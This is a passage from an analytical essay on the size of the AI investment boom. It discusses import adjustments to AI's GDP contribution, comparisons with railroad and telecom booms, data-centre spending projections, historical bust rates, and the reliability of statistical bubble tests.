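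Subtracting imports from the figures for both periods could therefore change the comparison with 2000. If American factories made more of the equipment in 2000, the gross figures overstate AI's relative contribution. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, puts AI's contribution at about 0.4 points and considers it small compared with the late 1990s. The St. Louis comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that technology investment was growing as fast as in the dot-com years, but weak evidence that AI was adding more to American output.

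Ignoring imports also led to a famous overestimate of AI's share of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that removed information equipment and software from GDP growth and left almost nothing. Others turned this into the claim, which Wells repeats, that AI accounted for 92 per cent of growth. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, the contribution net of imports averaged about 0.45 percentage points out of 1.6 in those two quarters, or 28 per cent.

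A correctly calculated share of growth can still mislead, because some parts of GDP shrink while others grow. In BEA figures reproduced by the blog MishTalk, information equipment, software and research added 1.52 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, while business investment as a whole added 1.39. The contribution from these categories equalled 109 per cent of the business investment total because other business investment fell.

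Soto and colleagues' estimate for the same quarter is much lower. They leave out research but add data centres and power facilities, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results in percentage points of annualised growth.

| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
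| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The net contribution grew fivefold in one quarter, which surely overstates the growth in AI's importance to the economy. Timing may explain part of the jump. If a company imports $10 billion of servers in December and installs them in January, they count as imports in one quarter and as equipment investment in the next. GDP still balances because statisticians record the uninstalled servers as inventories, but a calculation that ignores inventories shows a loss in the December quarter and a gain in the next. Averages over a year or more are less affected by these shifts between quarters.

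Soto and colleagues also have to guess what share of imported computers goes to businesses rather than households. They assume it matches the share of capital goods in all American imports of capital and consumer goods. If the United States imported $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, they would count 60 per cent of its computer imports against investment. This probably makes the deduction too small, because the true share for servers must be close to 100 per cent. The deduction also leaves out imported cooling, electrical and networking equipment. Research cited by Axios suggests that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports.

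Subtracting imports may hide some American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that the accounts may not record all the resulting American income as exports. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had raised American economic activity by about $160 billion since 2022, of which only about $45 billion appeared in official GDP, according to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*.

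Carpinelli and colleagues also measure the output of technology industries instead of starting from spending. This gives contributions of 0.5 and 0.7 points for the first two quarters of 2025, somewhat above their net investment figures. The output measure includes the services that data centres sell once they are running, but also a good deal of work unrelated to AI.

The most recent data still show a large import effect. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. That comparison excludes data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, also stresses imports and estimates the build-out's effect on the level of GDP at only about 0.3 per cent.

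### Three figures from $100 billion

Suppose a hyperscaler reports $100 billion of capital spending, with $20 billion going to warehouses and offices and $80 billion to data centres for AI. It builds 70 per cent of the data centres, by value, in the United States. Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that structures make up about 30 per cent of data-centre investment and equipment 70 per cent, and that 80 per cent of the equipment is imported.

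| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide | $100 billion − $20 billion | $80 billion |
| AI investment in the United States | 70% of $80 billion | $56 billion |
| of which structures | 30% of $56 billion | $16.8 billion |
| of which American-made equipment | 20% of $39.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| AI investment that adds to American GDP | $16.8 billion + $7.8 billion | $24.6 billion |

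An analyst could reasonably describe $80 billion, $56 billion or about $25 billion as the company's AI investment. Shareholders should care about the $80 billion, because the company has to earn a return on all of it. Comparisons with the railways or the electric utilities should use the $56 billion as a share of American GDP, since investment's share of GDP includes imported equipment. The $25 billion best indicates how much American production the spending directly supports.

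The last figure is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If American factories supplied half of the equipment instead of a fifth, that figure would rise to about $36 billion, while the other two would stay the same.

### Spending that would have happened anyway

Technology companies would still have built some data centres without AI. Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services, such as hosting websites and databases, probably still bring in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue. Bivens argues that some of the spending in companies' AI plans is ordinary computing investment relabelled as AI, or replaces computing investment they would have made anyway.

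Fox's article cites an estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue, that spending on AI data centres rose from 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025. Over about the same period, all American investment in information equipment and software rose by only 0.4 per cent of GDP. The comparison is rough, but if both figures are right and cover the same purchases, other technology spending fell by 0.6 per cent of GDP, and more than half of the new AI spending replaced it.

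That is probably too high. Nvidia also sells chips for data centres abroad, and the broader category leaves out buildings. The BEA includes imported technology in investment, but Fox believes it doesn't and so attributes most of the gap to imports. Some displacement is still likely, because a company with a fixed technology budget has to delay other purchases when it buys AI servers, and higher memory prices make ordinary computers less attractive.

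The trend method leaves out AI spending that replaces other computer spending. Suppose businesses would have spent $120 billion on ordinary computers without AI, but instead spend $90 billion on them and $160 billion on AI servers. The trend method subtracts the expected $120 billion from the $250 billion total and attributes $130 billion to AI. This correctly measures how much AI added to computer investment. But judging an overshoot requires the full $160 billion, because the owners of the AI servers need enough customers to pay for all of it, including the $30 billion that replaced spending on ordinary computers.

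## How large the AI boom is beside earlier ones

In July 2025 the analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), estimated that AI data centres' share of GDP was about a fifth of the railroads' share at their peak. Eight months later, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that AI would take a larger share than the railroads had. Most of the difference comes from the periods they compared, though AI spending also grew quickly between the two estimates. Kedrosky compared current AI spending with the railroads' peak year, while Van Nieuwerburgh compared projected AI spending over eight years with the railroads' average over 25.

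### The booms in one table

Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives averages for four earlier American booms. It cites no source for them, but its railroad figure of 2.4 per cent is close to the 2.5 per cent Ahamed gives for the 1870s and 1880s. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, gives figures for each boom's peak year instead of averages.

Estimates of AI spending differ in what they cover. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, divide the worldwide capital spending of the five hyperscalers by American GDP. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, count only data centres and chip factories in the United States.

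| Boom | Years | Share of GDP | Peak or average | Realised or projected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% | Peak | Realised | Odlyzko |
| American railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Average | Realised | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| American railroads | Early 1870s | Nearly 5% | Peak | Realised | Ahamed |
| American railroads | 1870 | 6.0% | Peak | Realised | Tunguz |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Average | Realised | Van Nieuwerburgh |
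| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Average | Realised | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Interstate highways | 1964 | 2.0% | Peak | Realised | Tunguz |
| Telecom | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Average | Realised | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Telecom | About 2000 | 1.2–1.5% | Peak | Realised | Doms; Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, United States | Mid-2025 | 1% | Level at that date | Realised | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| AI, five companies worldwide | 2025 | 1.2% | Single year | Realised | Wachter and Wachter |
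| AI, five companies worldwide | 2026 | 2.4% | Single year | Projected | Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, five companies worldwide | 2027 | 3.4% | Single year | Projected | Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, United States | 2025–2032 | 2.8%, 3.63% or 3.2%, depending on the draft | Average | Projected | Van Nieuwerburgh |

Whether the AI boom is larger than earlier ones depends on which figures are compared. AI's projected average of 2.8 per cent is higher than the railroads' average but little more than half of their peak. Companies' actual spending on AI by 2025 was about half of the railroads' average and roughly level with telecom's peak.

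It is fairer to compare averages with averages and peaks with peaks, but a projected average can include years well above it. If AI investment was 1 per cent of GDP in 2025 and its share then rose by the same amount every year, it would have to reach 5.4 per cent in 2032 to average 3.2 per cent over the eight years. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection could therefore imply a peak about as high as the railroads'.

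Averages also depend on the years they cover. The telecom average runs to 2003, so it includes the bust, and the railroad average includes the long slump after 1873. The AI projection assumes that building continues through 2032. A collapse in AI spending in 2029 would make its eight-year average much lower, as the bust did for telecom.

### Why the railroads' share is sometimes 6 per cent or more

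The date given for the 6 per cent figure varies by source. Tunguz gives it for 1870. Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure*, citing the research firm Exante Data, gives it for the 1880s. Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse* gives an average of 2 to 3 per cent and a peak approaching 6 per cent between about 1868 and 1873.

Tunguz credits the number to Ulmer, via an investment firm. Ulmer's yearly tables are in dollars, so someone must have divided them by an estimate of GDP. The tables show that railroads spent $388 million in 1870 and $429 million in 1871, including land. Ahamed's figures of $400 million and nearly 5 per cent imply a GDP of a little over $8 billion. If GDP was $8.2 billion, the railroads' share was 4.7 per cent in 1870 and 5.2 per cent in 1871.

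Spending would have been 6 per cent of GDP in 1870 only if GDP was about $6.5 billion. An older, lower estimate of GDP may explain the difference. The claim that the share was 6 per cent in the 1880s is harder to defend. Spending peaked that decade at $450 million in 1881, which would be 6 per cent only if GDP had been $7.5 billion. Ahamed's figures imply a larger GDP than that ten years earlier, when the economy was smaller.

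The dollar figures are also less reliable than they look. Ulmer's earliest sample of company spending, for the year to June 1873, covers companies with 23 per cent of the industry's assets. Ulmer scaled their spending up to $341 million for the whole industry. For the three years before that, Ulmer estimated spending by multiplying the miles of track added each year by an index of construction costs, and then by the ratio of spending to this product in 1873. The estimate for the peak year of 1871 therefore depends mostly on the miles of track added that year.

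Ulmer tested a similar method against the spending that railroads reported for 1912 to 1928. Its estimates were off by an average of 12 per cent, and by 46 per cent in the worst year. Ulmer thought the method worked better for the nineteenth century, when new lines made up more of the spending. A 12 per cent error would put the 1871 share between about 4.6 and 5.9 per cent. Railroad spending therefore probably peaked at about 5 per cent of GDP, and 6 per cent is about the highest share the evidence allows.

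Longer averages are more reliable. In the same test, nine-year averages were never off by more than 10 per cent. Railroad spending averaged $230 million a year from 1870 to 1878, a little over half its 1871 level.

Some writers say railroads took as much as 20 per cent of GDP. Semafor's *The AI spending boom doesn't entirely deserve comparisons to past frenzies* gives estimates of 6 to 20 per cent for the 1840s, but these are shares of all American capital spending. If investment is a fifth of GDP, 20 per cent of investment is only 4 per cent of GDP. In a forum post, tripletao asks where the GDP claim came from. It may be a garbled version of Semafor's range, or of Kedrosky's estimate that AI had reached 20 per cent of the railroads' share.

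### From gigawatts to a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh projects AI investment from the electrical capacity of planned data centres. The March draft starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes.

| Part of a 200-megawatt campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Building, at $11 million a megawatt | $2.2 billion |
| Substations, power lines and grid connection | $0.4 billion |
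| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion |

The equipment figure assumes that 70 per cent of the capacity, or 140 megawatts, runs AI chips at $40 million a megawatt. The total is $41 billion a gigawatt.

The draft then assumes that American capacity grows by 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032. The country had about 50 gigawatts in March 2026, with another 36 under construction. The rest of the calculation is

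200 gigawatts × $41 billion = $8.2 trillion

$8.2 trillion ÷ total GDP from 2025 to 2032 = 2.8%

If GDP was $30.5 trillion in 2025 and grows by 5 per cent a year, it totals about $291 trillion over the eight years, which does give 2.8 per cent.

Small changes to the assumptions can bring AI level with the railroads or below them. If computing equipment cost a fifth less, the average would fall to 2.4 per cent, the same as the railroads' average. Brandsaas and colleagues found that developers abandon about a third of planned data centres. If a third of the 200 gigawatts never got built, the average would be 1.9 per cent. Other changes would raise the average. Because the new capacity arrives from 2026 onwards, the cost could be spread over seven years instead of eight, which gives 3.1 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of replacing chips that wear out before 2032, because it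 counts each gigawatt only once.

Van Nieuwerburgh revised the projection twice. The September draft, for a Brookings Institution conference, raised the average to 3.63 per cent. A later version for the National Bureau of Economic Research lowered it to 3.2 per cent, according to *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026).

| Draft (2026) | Capacity completed by 2032 | Investment, 2025–2032 | Average share of GDP |
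|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 gigawatts | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September | 183 gigawatts | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
| October | 188 gigawatts | Nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

The September draft includes less capacity than the March draft at the same cost per gigawatt, but its total is much larger because it adds spending on projects that finish later. At $41 billion each, its 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion is spending before 2033 on a further 118 gigawatts that developers complete after that. This added spending accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 3.63.

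Including unfinished projects is reasonable, since companies have to pay for them as they build. But the average rose because Van Nieuwerburgh counted more kinds of spending, not because of news that the boom was growing. The 188 gigawatts in the October version would cost $7.7 trillion at the same price. That leaves a little over $1 trillion for everything else, so the allowance for later projects probably shrank.

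### Greenstein's objection

The economist Shane Greenstein accepts these numbers as a reasonable scenario, showing what would happen under certain assumptions, but objects to treating them as a forecast. A forecast has to allow for how prices, shortages, politics and competitors will change companies' plans, and should give probabilities for several outcomes. Greenstein thinks nearly 3 per cent of GDP is unlikely, partly because it would take a massive shift of labour and materials into data centres. The changes between drafts are another reason not to rely on any single draft.

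The paper's wording helps explain why readers mistook the scenario for a forecast. In the September abstract, Van Nieuwerburgh describes what such a build-out "would require", but the introduction says the planned projects will lead to $10.3 trillion of investment, without stating a condition. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) then presents the total as the paper's projection. The distinction matters to officials deciding on power lines, electricity rates and tax breaks, because customers may end up paying for power lines that nobody needs.

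Greenstein considers 1.6 per cent a year plausible, which is half of the 3.2 per cent. That would be the same as the interstate highways and twice telecom's average.

The hyperscalers' own plans give a rough check on this. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2025, 2.4 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, though no company has formally announced its spending for 2027. If 50 to 70 per cent of the money goes to the United States, spending there would be 1.7 to 2.4 per cent of GDP in 2027. If it then stayed at that level until 2032, the average for 2025 to 2032 would be 1.5 to 2.1 per cent.

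Greenstein's figure of half is therefore about what one would expect if the boom levelled off after 2027. Reaching 3.2 per cent would take several more years of rapid growth. This check is rough because company accounts leave out leased data centres and include some warehouses and ordinary computing.

Recent spending is a reason for caution about the lower figure. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues reported forecasts that American data-centre spending would rise from 0.5 per cent of GDP to between 0.8 and 1.3 per cent in five years. But Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* puts American spending on AI computing alone at $219 billion in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. The 2025 total is already about 0.7 per cent of GDP, excluding buildings.

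### What companies have spent so far

Li tracks a much broader measure of investment, American spending on equipment and intellectual property (which includes software and research) as a share of GDP. The share peaked at 11.5 per cent in 2000. After ten years in a fairly narrow range, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points between 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, to just below the 2000 peak.

The 0.8-point rise in the share is a better guide to AI's size than the near-record total, which also includes spending on delivery vans and drug research. The total was already just under 10.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, before the sharp rise, so its near-record level does not mean that the AI boom is as large as the dot-com boom. Li finds that the share has been rising about as fast as in the 1990s, but from a much higher starting level. The 0.8-point rise is still an imperfect measure, because it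 includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out data-centre buildings.

Narrower measures also suggest that the dot-com boom was bigger, at least until recently. According to Ahamed, information technology investment rose from 3 per cent of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5 per cent in 2000. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 the AI boom was about half as large as the dot-com boom. Total information technology investment had by then reached 5 per cent of GDP, above its 2000 peak, but it too had started from a higher level than in the dot-com boom.

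The asset manager Vanguard compares how quickly each boom grew. Its chart starts each boom at zero and tracks the rise in its share of GDP. The figures below are approximate.

| Boom | Rise in share of GDP | Time taken | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 1.2 points | 3 to 4 years | 0.34 points |
| AI, so far | 1.1 points | 3 to 4 years | 0.31 points |
| Railroads | 1.3 points | 5 years | 0.26 points |
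| Car manufacturing after the Second World War | 1.3 points | 5 years | 0.26 points |
| Telecom | 1.2 points | 5 to 6 years | 0.22 points |

The AI boom has grown faster than three of the four earlier booms and about as fast as the oil and gas boom. It has also exceeded Vanguard's December 2025 forecast of a rise of only about 1 point by the fourth year.

The comparison slightly overstates how fast AI has grown relative to the other booms, because Vanguard follows those booms to their peaks, and booms often slow down before they peak. AI's share fell at first, so starting the comparison a year later would make its growth look even faster.

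Vanguard's categories also differ from those in the table of booms. On Doms's figures, telecom companies' spending rose by about 0.6 points of GDP between 1995 and 2000, half of Vanguard's figure. Vanguard's 1.3 points for railroads is also much less than the difference between their average and their peak in the early 1870s. Vanguard is presumably using a broader measure of telecom, and either a different railroad boom or a smoother series. I trust the chart more for the rough speed of the AI boom than for its exact place in the ranking.

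### What size can show about an overshoot

A boom's size is a poor guide to whether it overshot. Investment in British railways reached 7.3 per cent of GDP and overshot, but so did investment in American telecom at a sixth of that share. Businesses were spending 1.7 per cent of GDP on computers and software in 1995, a larger share than telecom companies ever spent, and there was no crash. A boom overshoots when companies build more capital than customers will pay for, and that amount differs for each technology.

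Larger booms do not necessarily do more damage when they end. Aldasoro and colleagues looked at earlier investment booms in several countries. Two of these, Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s, were more than five times as large as the AI boom relative to GDP. On average, economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point after a boom ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was small by comparison.

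That result can be true even though the recession of 2001 was mild, because Aldasoro and colleagues compare growth in the year after each boom with average growth during it, and the American economy had been growing unusually fast in the late 1990s. The small number of booms also makes it hard to separate the effect of falling investment from the effects of other events in the same year.

Investing the same share of GDP can also leave behind different amounts of capital. Ulmer estimated that railroads lost about 1.5 per cent of their original value each year, so $100 of railroad was still worth about $85 after ten years. After the same period, $100 of equipment that loses a fifth of its remaining value each year would be worth about $11. A country that spends 2.4 per cent of GDP a year on short-lived equipment therefore adds much less to its capital stock than one that spends the same share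 on railroads.

Aldasoro and colleagues point out that companies using information technology did nearly all the investing in the dot-com boom, while companies that produce it are driving the AI boom. That makes the AI companies more like the disk-drive makers of the 1980s, who all bet on the same demand, than like the businesses that bought computers.

A boom's size is more useful for estimating how much revenue it needs. If companies spend nearly $9 trillion by 2032, a 10 per cent return would be almost $900 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of GDP. Revenue would have to be even higher to cover electricity, staff and replacement chips. Even so, AI would need a much smaller share of GDP than the British railways of the 1840s did. It is unclear whether customers will pay that much. Greenstein, who expects a smaller build-out than Van Nieuwerburgh does, still warned that spending was well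 ahead of revenue, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*.

The boom's size also limits how much a bust could directly subtract from GDP. If AI investment in the United States reached 2 per cent of GDP and then fell by 60 per cent, as telecom investment did, spending would drop by 1.2 per cent of GDP. If imports made up 56 per cent of the lost spending, as in the earlier example of a hyperscaler spending $100 billion, American production would fall by only about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Falling share prices and failed loans could do more harm.

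Wachter and Wachter use the size of the AI boom to infer what companies expect from AI. In their model, the best amount of capital for the AI industry rises in proportion to its productivity. If companies are investing sensibly, the spending projected for 2027 implies that AI has made the industry about 2.7 times as productive. That gain would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth in total by 2030, even without further breakthroughs.

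Inferring expected revenue from investment is a reasonable way to measure what companies believe, but it can't show that they are right. It may also overstate their optimism if they are spending mainly to keep up with rivals. In 1847, the same method would have implied that British railways expected enormous revenue, most of which came decades too late.

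## How often past technology booms ended badly, and what tests for bubbles can show

A boom's size is a poor guide to how it will end, so some analysts have counted how earlier booms ended. In November 2026 the analyst William Gildea reported that three in four technology booms had ended in a bust. The next day, news reports described a Deutsche Bank study in which AI shares showed three of five historical warning signals. Economists have also developed statistical tests for bubbles in technology shares. One of the most careful tests found no sign of a bubble in AI shares up to 2025, although it could easily have missed one.

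### Gildea's three in four

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, and three in four ended in a bust. British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s are two examples. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

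Most technologies never had such a boom. If each boom belonged to a different technology, about 150 of the 800, or 19 per cent, went through a boom and a bust. The three-in-four figure applies only to technologies already in a boom, as AI is.

Warren and Gildea do not say how they define a boom or a bust, and the result could depend heavily on both definitions. Counting any steep fall in construction as a bust would include build-outs that had been completed, while counting steep falls in share prices would include industries that had not overbuilt.

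The AI boom shares two traits with past booms that ended in busts, according to Warren and Gildea. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for part of the construction. Unlike in those earlier booms, on their estimates, construction has not yet exceeded demand from paying customers.

These traits are informative only if they were less common in the booms that ended well. Suppose 120 of the 150 busts relied on outside money, but so did 40 of the 50 other booms. Then 120 of the 160 booms with outside money went bust. That is three in four, the same share as among all 200 booms, so knowing that a boom relied on outside money would not change the odds of a bust.

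### If the count missed quiet booms

Historians are more likely to overlook a boom that faded gently than one that crashed, because a crash leaves behind bankruptcies, court cases and angry shareholders. The table assumes that Gildea found 150 busts and 50 quiet booms, and missed no busts.

| Share of quiet booms found | Actual number of quiet booms | Share of all booms that went bust |
|---|---|---|
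| All | 50 | 75% |
| Half | 100 | 60% |
| A third | 150 | 50% |
| A tenth | 500 | 23% |

The true rate of busts would be below one half only if Gildea had missed more than two-thirds of the quiet booms. That seems a lot to miss in a search of 800 technologies, which is much broader than the usual list of railways, radio and the internet. Gildea probably missed some busts too, because small technologies can fail and be forgotten. If Gildea missed the same proportion of busts as of quiet booms, the true rate would still be 75 per cent.

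Dividing history into booms is a harder problem. Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, which could count as three booms or one. Computers could count as one quiet, decades-long boom or as several smaller ones, including those that ended in the electronics bust of 1962 and the shakeout among disk-drive makers in the 1980s. Someone who knows how each episode ended can easily draw the boundaries around the crashes without meaning to.

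Booms also overlap. The crash of 1929 hit the shares of electric utilities, carmakers and radio companies together, so it provides less evidence than three separate crashes would. If Gildea's 200 booms were independent, the margin of error on the 75 per cent would be about 6 percentage points either way. If they came in groups of five that always ended the same way, there would be only 40 independent observations, and the margin would be about 13 points.

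### Deutsche Bank's five signals

Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies from the past 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors, and identified five signals that shares in companies at a technology's frontier may have peaked. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the thresholds for these signals.

| Signal | Present in AI shares |
|---|---|
| Frontier shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
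| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 per cent over those two years | Yes |
| The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| An index weighted towards the largest frontier companies has beaten an equally weighted one by 25 per cent in two years | No |
| The number of frontier companies has doubled in three years | No |

In earlier cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 per cent. This median may rest on very few cases, because 19 technologies spread evenly across the six possible scores (zero to five signals) would give only about three cases per score.

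The three signals present in AI shares are also closely related. If frontier shares double while the rest of the market rises by less than a third, they automatically beat it by 50 per cent. The third signal compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, so it also tends to appear when prices rise quickly.

Averaging ten years of earnings can make a company look expensive just because its profits grew recently. Suppose a company earned $1 a share for eight years, then $5, then $10, and its shares now cost $200. That is 20 times its latest earnings, but 87 times its ten-year average. The price might still be too high, but the higher ratio mostly reflects how recently the company's profits grew.

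The absence of the other two signals is not very reassuring either. A rapid increase in the number of companies would have been a useful warning about disk drives in the 1980s and telecom carriers in the 1990s. But a few large, established companies are doing much of the AI building, and they could overbuild without any new company going public.

The analysts knew how the earlier booms had ended when they chose the thresholds. Even three possible thresholds for each of the five signals would give 243 combinations, and some would fit 19 technologies well by luck. A fair test would fix the thresholds first and then apply them to booms the analysts had not studied.

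Deutsche Bank does not expect a shakeout to follow mechanically from the signals in its study. It found that past shakeouts usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of funding, and it thinks both are unlikely soon. Bankruptcies and mergers, which are common in a mature shakeout, have been rare among AI companies. Some coverage of the study is less cautious, such as *Die Börsenuhr tickt!* (2026), a German article with "horror pattern" in its headline.

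Deutsche Bank is less reassuring about funding in its own economic outlook for 2027. It notes that large central banks have started raising interest rates again and that markets often underestimate how far rates will rise, according to 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！德意志银行：2027年全球增速小幅升至3.5%* (2026).

### The fifth year

Deutsche Bank also found that shares in a new information technology typically beat the market by about 10 to 28 per cent a year in the first five years after its release. Their lead over the market peaked after about 5.4 years, and they typically lost half of it between the fifth and tenth years. Counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI shares would reach the 5.4-year mark in the spring of 2028.

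This pattern comes from only seven information technologies, according to 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026). It also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. Someone counting from that date would have expected AI shares to peak in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

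Deutsche Bank's figures on concentration are more useful for judging how much damage a crash could do. AI shares make up about 30 per cent of the value of America's 100 largest listed companies, down from 37 per cent in 2025. Railways once made up nearly 80 per cent. If AI shares fell by Gildea's median of 58 per cent and nothing else changed, the 100 companies' combined value would fall by about 17 per cent. When railways were at nearly 80 per cent, the same fall in their shares would have reduced the combined value by about 46 per cent.

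### Why a fall in share prices is not an overshoot

Measuring returns from the peak makes every boom look bad for investors, although hardly any bought at the top. If a share quadruples and then falls by 58 per cent, someone who bought before the rise is still up by 68 per cent. If it only doubles before the same fall, that investor is down by 16 per cent.

Long-term returns can be good even after a crash. American technology shares returned 14.1 per cent a year over the past 29 years, compared with 10 per cent for the whole market, according to figures from UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* reported by Cambridge Judge Business School. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $4,600 in technology shares and $1,600 in the whole market. But the period begins in about 1997, three years before the peak of March 2000, and the Nasdaq didn't return to that peak until 2015.

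The yearbook also reports that American railroad shares have beaten the market since 1900, even though railroads have shrunk from 63 per cent of the market's value to 1 per cent. This record measures the return from owning railroads, not from financing their construction. Many railroads had gone through bankruptcy by 1900, so buyers did not have to pay what the tracks had cost. The companies that bought cheap fibre after 2000 had the same advantage.

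Share prices can also collapse without much overbuilding, as those of British electric-light companies did in 1882. Conversely, if a very profitable company builds data centres that nobody needs, profits from its other businesses may keep its share price up, and the waste would not show up in a count of share-price crashes. Gildea's and Deutsche Bank's percentages are therefore better evidence about the risk to shareholders than about the risk of building too many data centres.

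### How a test for explosive prices works

Some economists look for bubbles in how prices move. Investors will hold an overpriced share only if they expect the excess to keep growing. Suppose a share is worth $100 for its dividends but sells for $110, and investors require a return of 8 per cent a year. They will pay the extra $10 only if they expect it to be worth $10.80 in a year. With a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts by then, the extra $10 must grow to $13.50 if it survives. While the bubble lasts, the price therefore rises faster and faster relative to the dividends.

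In 2015 the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published what is now the most widely used test for this acceleration. It can be applied to share prices or to the ratio of prices to dividends. In its simplest form, it estimates

change in the ratio next month = *a* + *b* × the ratio this month + random noise

If *b* is zero, the ratio follows a *random walk*, so its level does not help predict its next change. If *b* is negative, a high ratio tends to fall back. A positive *b* makes the ratio *explosive*. If *b* is 0.02, for example, it adds 1 point a month to a ratio of 50 and 2 points a month to a ratio of 100.

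To test whether prices were explosive in a particular month, an economist would:

1. Estimate *b* from a run of data ending in that month, and divide it by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Repeat this with many different starting months and keep the highest result. This lets a recent bubble show up even after decades of calm.
3. Simulate thousands of random walks, put them through the same steps, and find the level that only 5 per cent of them exceed. This matters because the highest of many results will often look impressive by chance.
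4. Count the month as explosive if the real data exceed that level, then move on to the next month.

Central banks use the test to watch for bubbles, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices around the world. But the simulations in the third step assume that prices would follow a random walk without a bubble, and a new technology can make that assumption wrong.

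### False alarms from a real technology

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, prove that a technology can make share prices explosive even when there is no bubble. In their model, a new technology gradually adds more to dividend growth as companies adopt it, then less as it matures. Investors know this will happen and pay for it in advance. If *δ* is the technology's addition to dividend growth in each year, it raises the logarithm of the share price in year *t* by

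*δ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *ρδ*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + *ρ*²*δ*<sub>*t*+3</sub> + …

Here *ρ* is a discount factor, about 0.97 a year for the American stock market, which gives less weight to growth that comes later.

Suppose investors know that a technology will raise a company's dividends by 20 per cent in a single step ten years from now. The share should cost about 15 per cent more today than it would without the technology, 17.5 per cent more with five years to go, and 20 per cent more with one year to go. In logarithms, this premium grows by about 3 per cent a year, exactly the rate at which a bubble would have to grow in the same model. Nobody could therefore tell from the price alone whether the premium was a bubble until the dividends rose or failed to rise.

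Chen and colleagues then simulated stock markets with a new technology and no bubble. A reliable test would have falsely detected a bubble in 5 per cent of them. The standard test did so in 93 per cent when they applied it to prices with the long-term trend removed, and in 100 per cent when they applied it to the price-dividend ratio.

The test raises so many false alarms that it provides hardly any information about whether a technology boom is a bubble. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a bubble, and the test detects 95 per cent of bubbles but also raises an alarm in 93 per cent of healthy booms. An alarm would then raise the chance of a bubble to only 50.5 per cent.

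These simulations assume that investors are right about the technology. Prices would look the same if investors were equally confident but wrong. The proof is a good reason to distrust the alarm, but not a reason to think that AI shares are fairly priced. It is a statistical counterpart to Pastor and Veronesi's argument that rational prices can look like a bubble.

### What the adjusted test finds

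Chen and colleagues try to fix the test by removing the effect of technology from share prices. They use three measures of technological progress: total factor productivity, investment in information technology, and patents granted. They estimate how these measures were related to share prices in an earlier, calmer period, and use that relationship to predict later prices. They then run the standard test on the difference between actual and predicted prices.

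For the Nasdaq in the 1990s, the standard test detects explosive prices briefly in May 1996 and again from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test detects them only from December 1999 to March 2000. The two tests date the start of the main episode one month apart, so the standard test did much better on the dot-com boom than the simulations might suggest.

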